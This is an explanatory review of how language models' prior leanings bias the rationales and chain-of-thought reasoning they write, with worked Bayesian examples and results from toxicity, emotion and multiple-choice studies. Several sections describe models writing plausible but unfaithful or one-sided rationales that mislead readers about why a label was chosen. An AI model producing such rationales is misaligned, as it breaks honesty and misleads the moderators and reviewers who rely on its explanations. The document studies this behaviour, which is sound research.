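# Preconception bias in rationales written by language models and its effect on classification accuracy

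## What a rationale is and how a prior can distort it

Large language models now do much of the text classification that people used to do by hand. A platform asks a model whether a comment is toxic, or a social scientist asks it which category fits a survey answer. Often the model also has to write its reasons. Preconception bias is the tendency of those reasons to support a category the model already favours, or one that someone has given it, more than the evidence in the text warrants. This can affect accuracy because moderators and other models use the reasons to decide how to classify the text, as does the model itself when it writes them before choosing a category.

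*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses the comment "you are awful at this" to show how much a label depends on the definition of toxicity. A model told to justify "toxic" could write that the comment addresses another person directly, belittles their ability and gives them nothing to act on. If told to justify "not toxic", it could write that the comment criticises a performance, contains no slur or threat, and is ordinary grumbling among people who play games together. Both rationales fit the wording of the comment, but each leaves out what the other mentions. The comment may well count as toxic under a gaming platform's rule against disruptive behaviour, but it may not under a hate-speech rule that requires an attack on a protected group.

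Pairs like this are easy to find. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates*, had people write a harmful and a non-harmful reading of each of 7,042 Chinese memes, and reviewers then scored the readings from 1 to 5. For the harmful memes, the harmful reading averaged 4.81 for soundness and the non-harmful one 4.25. For the harmless memes, the non-harmful reading averaged 4.65 and the harmful one 3.68. The correct reading scored higher on average in both cases, and the gap was wider for persuasiveness (4.71 against 3.27 for the harmless memes). But the incorrect readings still scored fairly well, and someone who sees only the incorrect reading has nothing to compare it with. The design partly explains those scores, because annotators redid any reading that a reviewer had scored below 2.5.

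### The terms

A label is the category assigned to an item, such as toxic or not toxic, or a judge's choice between two options. A rationale is text that gives reasons for a label, and a model can write it before or after choosing the label. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Sun (2026) distinguishes these free-text forms from highlights, which only mark the input words that influenced the prediction, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

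A model's prior, or preconception, is the label it favours before it writes any reasoning. The usual estimate of the prior is the direct answer, which is the label the model gives, or the probabilities it assigns to the labels, without reasoning first. For multiple-choice questions, Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, average the log probabilities of the words in each answer option and rescale the results so that they sum to one. They measure the strength of the prior by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even spread. With two labels, a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 and is hardly a preconception, while a 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.29. The direct answer is a proxy, because nobody can observe what a model "believes" about a question. Some commercial models also do not expose the probabilities.

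A model can write its rationale before the label (explain-then-predict) or after it (predict-then-explain). A label-conditioned rationale is one that a model writes after being told which label to justify. Post-hoc rationalization is writing reasons for a conclusion already reached on other grounds. A cue is information shown with an item that is not evidence about the item, such as a badge or a suggested answer.

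Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what actually determined the label. Sun separates it from plausibility (whether the explanation looks coherent to a person) and utility (whether it helps the person do the task), because a rationale can be plausible without being faithful. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, give a made-up case in which a moderation model removes a comment and explains that it contains a certain swear word, "which is a personal attack". The comment actually praises a new barbecue restaurant and uses the swear word as an adjective. A moderator could not catch the error from the free-text reason but would see it immediately in a quotation of the comment. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly argues that for models of human choice, predicting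 a decision, generating a rationale for it and explaining it are three different claims, each needing its own evidence.

"Preconception bias" is a working name, not an established term. Most studies use the term "confirmation bias", and others use "rationalization bias" or "belief entrenchment". Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) come closest to this wording in *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models*, where they warn that rationales taken directly from a model "can be biased by preconceptions, potentially leading to wrong labels". Their example is a harmful meme that sets Jesus beside scarecrows. When asked simply whether the meme was harmless or harmful, the model tended towards harmless and described a playful visual comparison, leaving out the religious background. This is a single example, and Lin and colleagues did not measure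 how often such bias occurs.

The more common name, confirmation bias, comes from psychology, where it means people's tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that confirm what they already believe. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, take their definition from a 1998 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, as do Wan and colleagues. Kim and Torr trace the research back to Peter Wason's work in the 1960s, and add that people show the bias in how they pose questions as well as in how they read the answers. Wan and colleagues note that the bias is more pervasive in tasks that call for subjective interpretation and background knowledge than in tasks that formal logic can settle. Toxicity labelling is clearly the first kind of task. A model's output can show a similar pattern without anything like the pride or commitment that may lead a person to defend a belief.

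### Where the favoured label comes from

The effect of a prior on a rationale depends heavily on whether someone else supplies the label, the model has already stated its own, or the model only leans towards one.

Researchers often give the model the label on purpose. *Reasoner Outperforms* (2024), a paper on detecting the stance of social media comments, reports that GPT-3.5 averaged an F1 of only about 70 (F1 is an accuracy-like score out of 100) when it classified stances by itself. The researchers wanted accurate rationales, so they instead wrote a prompt that stated the true stance and ended with the word "because", and the model filled in the rest. This guarantees a rationale for the right label, but the rationale may contain nothing that would have led a model to that label.

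A prompt can also imply a label without stating it. According to Media Bias Group's *Plausibility Machines*, a model asked to identify bias in a news article will identify some, however little there is. Readers' ratings of bias generally became more accurate after they read an explanation, but for articles with little or no bias, the model's explanations led them to overestimate it.

When a model states its label before its rationale, as in predict-then-explain, the label influences the rationale. A language model produces each word based on the words before it, so text that already contains the label "toxic" is far more likely to continue with reasons for "toxic" than with a retraction. A one-sided rationale can't change the label on that item, because the label came first. Any harm is to people who later read the rationale or train models on it.

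A leaning is harder to see because it isn't written down. It may come from training or from the wording of the question. In Kim and Torr's example, one version of a question asks what scientific studies confirm that the food additive MSG is safe, while another asks for the specific health risks that science has proven it to cause. Kim and Torr found that rewordings of this kind shifted factual accuracy substantially. They model a response as a weighted mixture over unobserved "latent concepts", such as different readings of the task. On this account, the wording of the prompt shifts the weights before the model starts its answer.

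### The two places where a prior can act

Wan and colleagues write the case of a leaning as a product of two probabilities. With Q for the question (here, the item and the labelling instructions), B for the prior, R for the rationale and A for the answer:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

The left side is the probability that the model writes a particular rationale and then gives a particular answer. The first factor on the right covers writing the rationale, where B can change which facts about the comment the model includes. The second factor covers going from the rationale to the answer. B can affect this step too, because two models given the same rationale may still choose different labels if their priors differ.

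Suppose B acts only on the writing. Then the answer follows from the rationale, the rationale is faithful in that sense, and the trouble is that it is lopsided. Suppose instead that B acts only on the final step. Then the rationale may be a balanced account of the comment, and the model gives the label it would have given anyway. A fix for one of these does little for the other: a better-balanced rationale is no help to a model that does not use it. (Wan and colleagues report signs of the prior at both stages in the small open models they tested.)

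In predict-then-explain, the answer comes first, so the product becomes P(A | Q, B) × P(R | Q, A, B). The first factor determines the answer and does not include R, so a rationale written afterwards cannot change its own label.

A fixed model computes B from Q, so B cannot vary independently of the question. Differences in results between questions with strong and weak priors can therefore reflect other differences between the questions. For example, those with strong priors may be easier. Wan and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping questions with similar entropy. To remove it, an experimenter has to change the favoured label without changing the item.

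### How a selection of true facts misleads

A rationale can be biased even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a reader starts with a 0.60 probability that a comment is toxic, or odds of 3 to 2. The comment and its context contain six independent pieces of evidence, three for "toxic" and three against. Each piece in favour is twice as likely to appear with a toxic comment as with other comments (a likelihood ratio of 2), and each piece against is half as likely (a ratio of 1/2). Bayes' rule therefore doubles the odds for each piece in favour and halves them for each piece against.

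A rationale that lists all six pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by 8 and divides them by 8, so the reader stays at 0.60. If it lists only the three in favour of "toxic", a reader who mistakes them for all the evidence moves from 3:2 to 12:1, a probability of 0.92. Including one piece against "toxic" makes the rationale look balanced but still leaves the odds at 6:1, or 0.86. If the writer had been told to justify "not toxic" for the same comment and had listed only the three pieces against "toxic", the same reader would have ended at 3:16, or 0.16.

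If the writer can always find three points for whichever label it favours, those points are no evidence for the label, and a reader who knew this would not be swayed by them. In practice, rationales do sway readers. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), rationales for an answer raised its plausibility ratings and rationales against it lowered them, among both people and models.

With chain of thought, the model reads its own rationale, which adds the problem of double counting. Its direct answer of 0.60 came from reading this comment, so it may already reflect all six pieces. If it does, multiplying by 8 for three of them counts those three twice. The model should end at 0.60 whatever its rationale lists, unless writing out the steps reveals something the direct answer missed, which is the reason for asking a model to reason.

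The natural remedy is to show both sides, as Lin and colleagues did. In their system, one model wrote two rationales for every meme, one for "harmful" and one for "harmless", regardless of the true label. A smaller model, trained for the task, used both to classify the meme. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of memes: Harm-C (about COVID-19), Harm-P (US politics) and FHM (Facebook's hateful memes challenge).

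| What the small model read besides the meme | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 83.33 | 88.17 | 73.60 |
| Harmful rationale only | 82.20 | 89.06 | 70.60 |
| Harmless rationale only | 85.31 | 88.75 | 72.60 |
| Both, in fixed order | 85.59 | 88.44 | 71.40 |
| Both, with a large model's preferred one first | 87.00 | 90.73 | 75.60 |

On FHM, the small model did worse with either one-sided rationale than with no rationale, which fits the arithmetic above. But it also did worse than with none when given both rationales in a fixed order, and on Harm-P that setup did slightly worse than either rationale alone. Clear gains appear only in the last row, where the order of the rationales shows which side a large model thought was right. The test sets are also small (three points on FHM is 15 memes), and a model trained on one-sided rationales has a chance to learn how far to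 discount them, unlike an ordinary reader. So the experiment is better evidence for the whole system than for two-sided rationales in themselves. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) conceded in their follow-up, *ExplainHM++*, that a simple debate "remains vulnerable" because it depends on how well the underlying model understands the meme, and they added a step that retrieves sample memes.

### What the bias costs in accuracy

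A correction turns a wrong direct answer into a right one after reasoning, and a corruption does the reverse. Items that stay right or stay wrong do not affect the difference, so for any set of items:

accuracy after reasoning = accuracy before + share corrected − share corrupted

Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gets 700 right by direct answer. It then reasons about each one, corrects 90 wrong answers and corrupts 40 right ones, which raises its accuracy to 75%. A biased reasoner that starts from the same answers and mostly defends them makes only 20 corrections and 10 corruptions, so it reaches 71%. In this example, the bias lowers accuracy because it prevents 70 corrections but only 30 corruptions. The biased reasoner still improved on its direct answers, so anyone who compared only its accuracy before and after reasoning would conclude that reasoning had helped and miss the bias.

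How much the bias hurts accuracy also depends on how accurate the direct answers were. In the example, the open-minded reasoner fixed 30% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 6% of its right ones, while the biased one fixed about 7% and spoiled a little over 1%. Suppose those rates hold on an easier set where 900 of 1,000 direct answers are right. The open-minded reasoner's accuracy then drops to about 87.9%, and the biased one's only to about 89.4%, because there are few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil.

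Wan and colleagues found changes in both directions with Mistral-7B. When it reasoned first, its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.0% on a set of common-sense questions and rose from 21.7% to 34.3% on a set of algebra problems. By the identity, corruptions outnumbered corrections by 21 per 1,000 on the first set, and corrections outnumbered corruptions by 126 per 1,000 on the second. The two accuracies give only the difference, and a difference of 21 could come from 10 corrections and 31 corruptions or from 200 and 221, so a study of bias needs the separate counts.

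### When keeping a prior is justified

A model can keep its first answer after reasoning without being biased. Its confident answers are more likely to be right if its confidence is informative, so sound reasoning will often confirm them. Suppose a model's direct answers at 0.90 confidence are right 90% of the time, and its reasoning always finds the correct answer. It will then keep 90% of those direct answers. A one-sided rationale is also weak evidence of bias, since some comments are plainly toxic and an accurate account of them will be one-sided.

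Confidence is only a partial defence, however, because a model can be confident in its answer to a slightly different question from the one it was asked. Casanova and colleagues found that models stayed just as confident when they applied a definition of toxicity that was wrong for the task, and that confident mistakes were especially hard to fix with better prompts.

Better evidence comes from changing the favoured label while keeping the item fixed. If the same comment then gets a different verdict, or the same verdict supported by different "facts", the comment cannot have caused the change. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests this by having a judge model compare two summaries written by the same model but labelled as coming from different kinds of system, and the verdicts change with the labels. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* similarly recommends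 running the question with and without the named source and treating a changed result as a likely sign of bias.

A shift towards the label is by itself proof of bias only if the label is uninformative. If a careful expert assigned the label, it is evidence and the model is right to shift towards it, though the size of the shift would still matter.

One can also compare label-conditioned rationales with ones that the same model writes without being given the label. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) did this for models that judge whether images are persuasive, and found average similarities of about 92% on two automatic measures of meaning. This offers some reassurance to people who train on label-conditioned rationales, but the paper limits its conclusion to cases where the model also reaches the correct label unaided. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover the more worrying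 cases, in which the supplied label conflicts with the model's own. Two rationales about the same picture will also share much of their content, so they can score high on similarity even when they argue for opposite labels.

The remaining kind of evidence, which needs no swapped labels, is a predictable change in belief during reasoning. A reasoner that uses evidence properly cannot predict which way its belief will move. At 0.60 it may expect to end up at 0.80 or 0.40, but if the two are equally likely, the average is still 0.60. If it expected an average of 0.70, it should already be at 0.70. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and researchers have used the property to test forecasting models. If beliefs that start high tend to rise after reasoning and beliefs that start low tend to fall, the prior may be reinforcing itself. The same pattern can also appear because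 the initial probabilities were too close to 0.5. If a model assigns 0.60 to claims that are true 70% of the time, its probabilities should drift upwards as it reasons. Telling the two explanations apart requires the true labels.

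## How toxicity and emotion labels follow the model's own definitions

A model may favour the label "toxic" because of something in the comment, or because it learned a broad definition of toxicity in training. Such a definition is a preconception about the whole task, so it can bias thousands of labels in the same direction. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tests how much such preconceptions determine a model's labels when the prompt supplies a definition.

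The study tested nine models on five datasets: two of social media posts and one each of game chat, news comments and forum comments. Each dataset had its own definition. One of the social media sets counted only attacks on groups defined by traits such as race or religion, while the other counted any profanity. Each model labelled 1,000 comments per dataset and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The models wrote no rationales, so the study measures their prior but not its effect on reasoning. All nine, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

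### Comparing a model's concept with the definition

Casanova and colleagues call their measure definition-specific familiarity. They asked each model to describe in its own words what content qualifies as, say, toxic. A sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then processed both this description and the dataset's official definition. With m for the numbers from the model's description and d for those from the definition, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

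familiarity = (m · d) / (‖m‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning. The researchers averaged the score over six encoders so that it would not depend on any one encoder's quirks.

Familiarity had a correlation of +0.74 with accuracy, but much of that came from differences between datasets. The forum comments had both the lowest familiarity (0.46) and the lowest accuracy (70.5%), and they may be harder to label. Within the same dataset, models with higher familiarity still tended to label more accurately. After removing average differences between datasets, the correlation was +0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62), which accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. This analysis added a sixth dataset to the other five, for a total of 54 pairs of a model and a dataset.

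A model might also do well because it saw the comments during training. To check, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a comment and scored how closely its continuation matched the rest, using one measure of shared word sequences and two of similarity in meaning. After the same adjustment for datasets, these scores correlated with accuracy at −0.15 to −0.19, so there was no sign that memorization helped. But the word-sequence score averaged below 0.09 out of 1 on every dataset, which means the models could reproduce almost none of the text and the check had little memorization to compare with accuracy. The check also can't rule out that a model had learned a dataset's labelling patterns without memorizing its comments.

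Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that a closer concept causes better labels. A generally stronger model could both write a fuller description and label more accurately, and adjusting for the dataset does not rule this out.

### How many errors survive the right definition

If a model's concept doesn't fit the task, the obvious fix is to put the right definition in the prompt. This raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, although it changed 11.3% of the labels. With two labels, every change is either a correction or a corruption, so these averages imply about 6.5 corrections and 4.8 corruptions per 100 comments. About two-thirds of the original errors survived. (The study's headline figure, that prompting corrects 34.8% of errors, is close to this but measures something else. Its counts imply eight prompts per error, five of them with a definition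 borrowed from another dataset.)

Errors persisted more often in a follow-up with six of the models, which could see their earlier answers and confidence scores throughout. The researchers first added a few labelled examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. After the examples and the definition, 83.7% of the errors remained, and after the request, 81.3% did. Of the errors that models had initially made with more than 90% confidence, 91.5% remained after all three steps. Seeing its own earlier answer may make a model more likely to repeat it, but the comparison is only weak evidence of this because the two analyses also differ in other ways.

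*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found that examples alone did little to improve hate-speech labelling. After seeing eight correctly labelled examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 84.7% of comments the same label as before. Its label changed from wrong to right on about 7.9% of comments and from right to wrong on 7.5%, so accuracy rose only from 66.4% to 66.8%. The same model can learn from examples on other tasks. Eight examples raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4% when it had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing.

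### What a wrong definition does

Casanova and colleagues also deliberately gave the models definitions from other datasets. The table orders these definitions from narrow ones, which require an attack on someone's identity, to broad ones, which cover almost any rudeness. Changes are relative to the labels the models gave without a definition.

| Definition in the prompt | Too many (+) or too few (−) positive labels, in points | Labels changed (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
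|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | reference | 11.3 | 88.1 | 82.0 |
| Hate speech (Fox News) | −7.2 | 17.5 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | −12.1 | 23.1 | 88.1 | 78.5 |
| Toxicity (GameTox) | +0.5 | 15.4 | 86.5 | 79.6 |
| Offensive language (OLID) | +5.1 | 10.9 | 89.1 | 81.9 |
| Toxicity in general | +8.8 | 9.2 | 85.0 | 81.1 |
| Toxicity in gaming | +13.1 | 13.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 |

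The definitions clearly affected the models' labels. Narrow definitions made the models label too few comments as toxic or hateful, and the broadest made them label too many. This is compatible with the persistent errors, because a definition can change how bad a comment must be to count as toxic without changing which comments the model ranks as worst. The AUC, a measure of ranking, supports this reading. It averaged 0.868 with no definition and 0.864 with the correct one, even though accuracy rose.

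Average accuracy was higher with the Fox News definition than with the correct ones, but the comparison is uneven because the Fox News average leaves out the Fox News comments. Those comments were among the hardest to label, and the Fox News definition would have been the correct one for them. Accuracy on them varied widely with the choice of wrong definition. It was 78.4% with Twitter's hate-speech definition, which is similar to the correct one, and 61.6% with the gaming definition.

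Confidence was 87.0% with no definition and stayed between 85.0% and 90.6% with every definition, right or wrong, so it did not reveal these effects. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect only how sure a model is under the instructions it receives.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task. A model's stated confidence predicted whether it would repeat its label better than it predicted whether people agreed with that label. Asking for a confidence score also raised the share of tweets marked offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

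### Collapse to the prior in emotion and morality labels

An example with written reasoning might teach a model more than a bare label, because it shows how the label follows from the text. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger Language Models Don’t Care How You Think*, using two tasks where people often disagree. One was to find emotions in online posts, using seven groups such as anger and joy, and the other was to find six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. They used 100 test posts per task and six models, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4o mini. The prompts included up to 15 posts with human labels, each with a chain of thought written by an expert to connect the post to its labels.

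To estimate the prior, the researchers shuffled these examples so that posts, reasoning and labels no longer belonged together. A shuffled prompt still shows the format and the possible labels, but a model can't learn from it which posts deserve which label. With intact examples, the larger and more capable models still gave answers closer to their shuffled-prompt answers than to the human labels. If they had learned the human labelling from the examples, their answers should have moved towards the human labels. Chain of thought did about as well as examples without reasoning, and only smaller models clearly gained from it. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, had already reported a strong influence of the prior in prompts without reasoning.

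A reader who saw only a reasonable rationale would have had trouble telling whether the examples had influenced it. Experts judged 99% of GPT-4o mini's rationales reasonable on the morality task and 95% on the emotion task. With shuffled examples, they still judged 81% and 89% reasonable.

Later work found that the collapse does not always happen. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024), one annotator applied the "authority" label more readily than the other annotators, even when a post mentioned just one authority figure. When the prompt's examples came from this annotator, the models' F1 scores on that label improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompting method. Consistent examples therefore seem able to change a model's predictions, although the evidence here is one pattern in one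 person's labels.

How a model learned to reason also affects how well it predicts disagreement among annotators. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict what share of annotators would choose a label, on tasks that included hate speech and emotion. On the most disputed items, chain of thought helped ordinary chat models in 70% of comparisons, but models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer beat their chat counterparts in only 18%.

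### Preferences for certain label words

A model can also overuse a label for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, call this label bias, and found it in ten models across 279 tasks, even after attempts to correct it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measure it on test sets where every answer is correct equally often. They take half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's true share and the share the model gives it. A model that says "no" to 70% of such yes/no questions scores ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. To correct the bias, they average the log probability of each answer over about 100 balanced questions and subtract that average from the answer's log probability on every new question:

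corrected score(y) = log p(y | x) − average log p(y)

Here x is the question and y a possible answer. The correction raised Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9% on one set of yes/no reading questions but had almost no effect on four-option exam questions. It requires access to the model's probabilities. A correction for one model or prompt format carried over to another only about 10% of the time. Bhatt and Ivanova did not test it on toxicity. It could not repair a mistaken concept of toxicity, because with two labels it shifts the log odds of every comment by the same amount. This can change how many comments are labeled toxic but not how the model ranks them by toxicity.

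### Bias or disagreement about meaning

These errors may not be bias, since people also disagree about what is toxic. Casanova and colleagues accept part of this objection, acknowledging that their accuracy figures measure how well a model follows each dataset's policy, not whether the policy is right.

Some apparent errors come from the human labels. Datasets often combine several annotators' labels by majority vote, and the result may not follow any one person's standard. In *Aggregation Artifacts*, models given examples from one source usually matched most individual annotators better than they matched the majority label. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) included the test post itself, with its human emotion label, among the examples, so the model only had to copy the label. When GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini gave a different label, human raters tended to prefer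 the model's. The raters were six student colleagues of the researchers, but the result suggests that some of the original labels were mistakes.

The same raters showed no such preference for GPT-4's ordinary predictions, so its departures from the human labels were not generally improvements. In *Aggregation Artifacts*, a small classifier trained on the majority labels also outperformed every large model. The labels contained a learnable pattern that the large models missed, so noise can't fully explain the disagreement.

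A definition of toxicity in the prompt should settle which meaning applies, even if people would dispute the definition, but it still leaves room for interpretation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that models gave more inconsistent labels when two definitions differed in elements such as implicit hate or exceptions. But wording can't explain differences between models that receive the same text. Reiter and colleagues gave models identical definitions and tweets, and found that GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o mini 39.8%. Task design also affects people's labels, but less than it affects models' labels. The standard deviation of the estimated shares was about 3 percentage points across versions of the human task and nearly 6 across versions of the models' task.

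*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person had limited effect on subtle subjective tasks. If models could readily apply different people's readings, the persona should have changed their labels more. The words that models selected as reasons also matched the choices of white annotators much more closely than those of other groups, whichever persona the prompt assigned. These results look more like one built-in reading than a neutral reflection of human disagreement.

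Disagreement between annotators and faulty labels probably explain a good share of the errors on emotion and some of those on toxicity. But models still make errors when given an explicit definition, and results differ widely between models given the same one, which suggests that learned concepts also play a part. A cleaner test would count the errors that models still make with the correct definition on comments that every annotator labelled the same way.

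## How a first leaning shapes reasoning on multiple-choice questions

The toxicity studies mostly compared labels, so they provide little evidence of how a leaning affects the reasoning a model writes. Wan and colleagues examined that reasoning on multiple-choice questions with answer keys. They tested three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B) on five question sets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), SocialIQA (social situations), PIQA (physical tasks), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that depend on several facts) and AQuA (algebra word problems).

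### Measuring the prior

Wan and colleagues estimate a prior's strength from the entropy of the direct answer's probabilities. With n options and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Low entropy means a strong prior, whether or not the favoured option is right. A second measure, which they call empirical difficulty, brings in the answer key:

difficulty = log p(most probable wrong option) − log p(right option)

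If a model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 to a question's five options, the entropy is about 0.27. The difficulty is ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.89, if the second option is right, and about −2.89 if the first is right. The entropy is the same in both cases.

Difficulty also shows how far the reasoning has to shift the model's initial probabilities. In this example, a rationale would have to multiply the odds of the second option against the first by 18 to make the two equally likely. If the model had started at 0.40 for the wrong option and 0.30 for the right one, a factor of about 1.3 would have been enough.

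Wan and colleagues separated the prior's effect on the rationale from its effect on the final answer by identifying which option each rationale supported. Four larger models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the rationale and voted on which option it supported. The small model then chose an option after reading the same rationale without its closing sentence, which stated the answer. They counted the rationale as repeating the prior if the vote matched the direct answer, and the small model as following the rationale if its choice matched the vote. The larger models also saw the question, so what they had learned in training may have affected some votes.

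### What the prior does to the rationale

The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, with ten rationales per question. When its prior was strong, Mistral wrote shorter rationales, with a larger share about the option it ended up supporting and a smaller share about what was wrong with the others. These rationales more often stated a conclusion outright along the way, and they more often supported the direct answer. Mistral showed similar patterns on SocialIQA, and OLMo2 showed several of them on CommonsenseQA.

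Easy questions could produce the same patterns, so cases where the model started out confidently wrong are more informative. Reasoning seldom corrected these answers. As difficulty rose, Mistral's final accuracy fell steadily, but the rate at which it followed its own rationales changed much less. So when Mistral chose the wrong option, its rationale had usually already argued for it.

When a model answers a question wrong both directly and after reasoning, the cause could be preconception bias or a lack of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned something false about revolving doors will get a question about them wrong both times, even if its first answer has no influence on the second.

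The strength of the correlations is also hard to judge, because Wan and colleagues sorted the questions into more than a hundred narrow bands of entropy and calculated the correlations on the band averages. Averaging removes noise from individual questions, so the relationship looks stronger than it is across single questions. If the correlation across single questions were 0.2, averaging over bands of 12 questions would raise it to about 0.58.

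### What the prior does to the final step

For the step from rationale to answer, Wan and colleagues measured how much a rationale raised the probability of the option it supported. With Q for the question, R for the rationale and a for that option:

informativeness = log [ P(a | Q, R) / P(a | Q) ]

Wan and colleagues then compared questions with similar entropy. When Mistral's prior was weak, this score depended a good deal on the rationale's content, such as how directly it explained the option and whether it was enough to answer the question by itself. Content mattered less when the prior was strong. They conclude that a confident model relies on its prior rather than the rationale.

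The measure has a ceiling that could produce much of this pattern. An option that starts at 0.90 can score at most 0.11 because it can't rise above 1, while one that starts at 0.30 can score up to 1.20. Rationales written under a strong prior usually support the direct answer, so both good and bad ones score close to zero. This would weaken the link between content and score even in a model that made full use of every rationale. The pattern was also less clear in OLMo2.

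Mistral departed from its own rationale most often when its prior was weak. On CommonsenseQA, it followed about 96% of the rationales that stated a conclusion before the end, compared with 78% to 82% of those that didn't.

A better test gives the model a rationale that contradicts its first leaning, which avoids a ceiling effect. Wan and colleagues did this by having Mistral and OLMo2 read each other's rationales. They kept only the questions where the rationale supported a different option from the reading model's direct answer and contained enough information to settle the question. The table shows how often the reading model switched to the option the rationale supported.

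| Questions | Writer | Reader | Strong prior (%) | Medium (%) | Weak prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| SocialIQA | Mistral | OLMo2 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2 | Mistral | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

The stronger the reader's prior, the less often it followed the other model. This is good evidence that the prior affects the final step, but not yet evidence of an error, because any reader that combines a prior with new evidence should behave this way. A rationale strong enough to overturn a prior of 0.40 against 0.30 may be far too weak to overturn one of 0.90 against 0.05. Wan and colleagues also don't split the results by which model was right when the two disagreed. If the confident readers were usually correct, keeping their answers helped them. Even with a strong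 prior, the reader followed the other model in 38% to 51% of cases.

### Accuracy on six tasks

The next table shows each model's accuracy in per cent, first when answering directly and then after reasoning. One row repeats StrategyQA with the necessary facts written into the question.

| Task (questions, options) | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (1,221, 5) | 71.1 → 69.0 | 70.5 → 74.2 | 62.3 → 76.6 |
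| SocialIQA (1,954, 3) | 65.1 → 65.3 | 56.4 → 63.1 | 54.2 → 64.3 |
| PIQA (1,838, 2) | 80.4 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 66.6 → 71.3 |
| StrategyQA (229, 2) | 59.4 → 62.9 | 64.2 → 66.8 | 57.2 → 60.7 |
| StrategyQA with facts (229, 2) | 73.4 → 80.8 | 76.0 → 81.7 | 71.2 → 73.8 |
| AQuA (254, 5) | 21.7 → 34.3 | 29.1 → 48.0 | 24.4 → 52.8 |

The table lists the tasks from most to least vulnerable to confirmation bias, following Wan and colleagues' ranking. CommonsenseQA is the most vulnerable, and PIQA and StrategyQA are about equally vulnerable. If this bias is what limits reasoning, the gains should increase down the table. Mistral's gains nearly follow this order, with PIQA slightly out of place. Llama3's show no clear order until AQuA. OLMo2's gains start at 14.3 points on CommonsenseQA and shrink with each row until AQuA, the opposite of the prediction.

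Wan and colleagues reply that Mistral had stronger priors than the other two models on nearly every task, so the others were less prone to the bias. That could explain why OLMo2 gained more than Mistral overall, but not why its gains across tasks were in the reverse of the predicted order. They also ranked the tasks by their own judgement of how subjective each one is and how much unstated knowledge it needs. They placed CommonsenseQA above SocialIQA because entropy is a more reliable measure with five options than with three, which concerns measurement rather than how people or models reason.

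The StrategyQA rows are the closest to an experiment because the questions stay the same and only the facts are added. If a model's prior distorts which facts it recalls, supplying the facts should make its reasoning more useful. Mistral's gain from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points and Llama3's from 2.6 to 5.7, as predicted, but OLMo2's fell from 3.5 to 2.6. With 229 questions, these changes equal about nine more questions for Mistral, seven more for Llama3 and two fewer for OLMo2. Adding the facts had a much larger effect on the accuracy of direct answers than on the gain from reasoning, raising direct-answer accuracy by 12 to 14 points in all three models.

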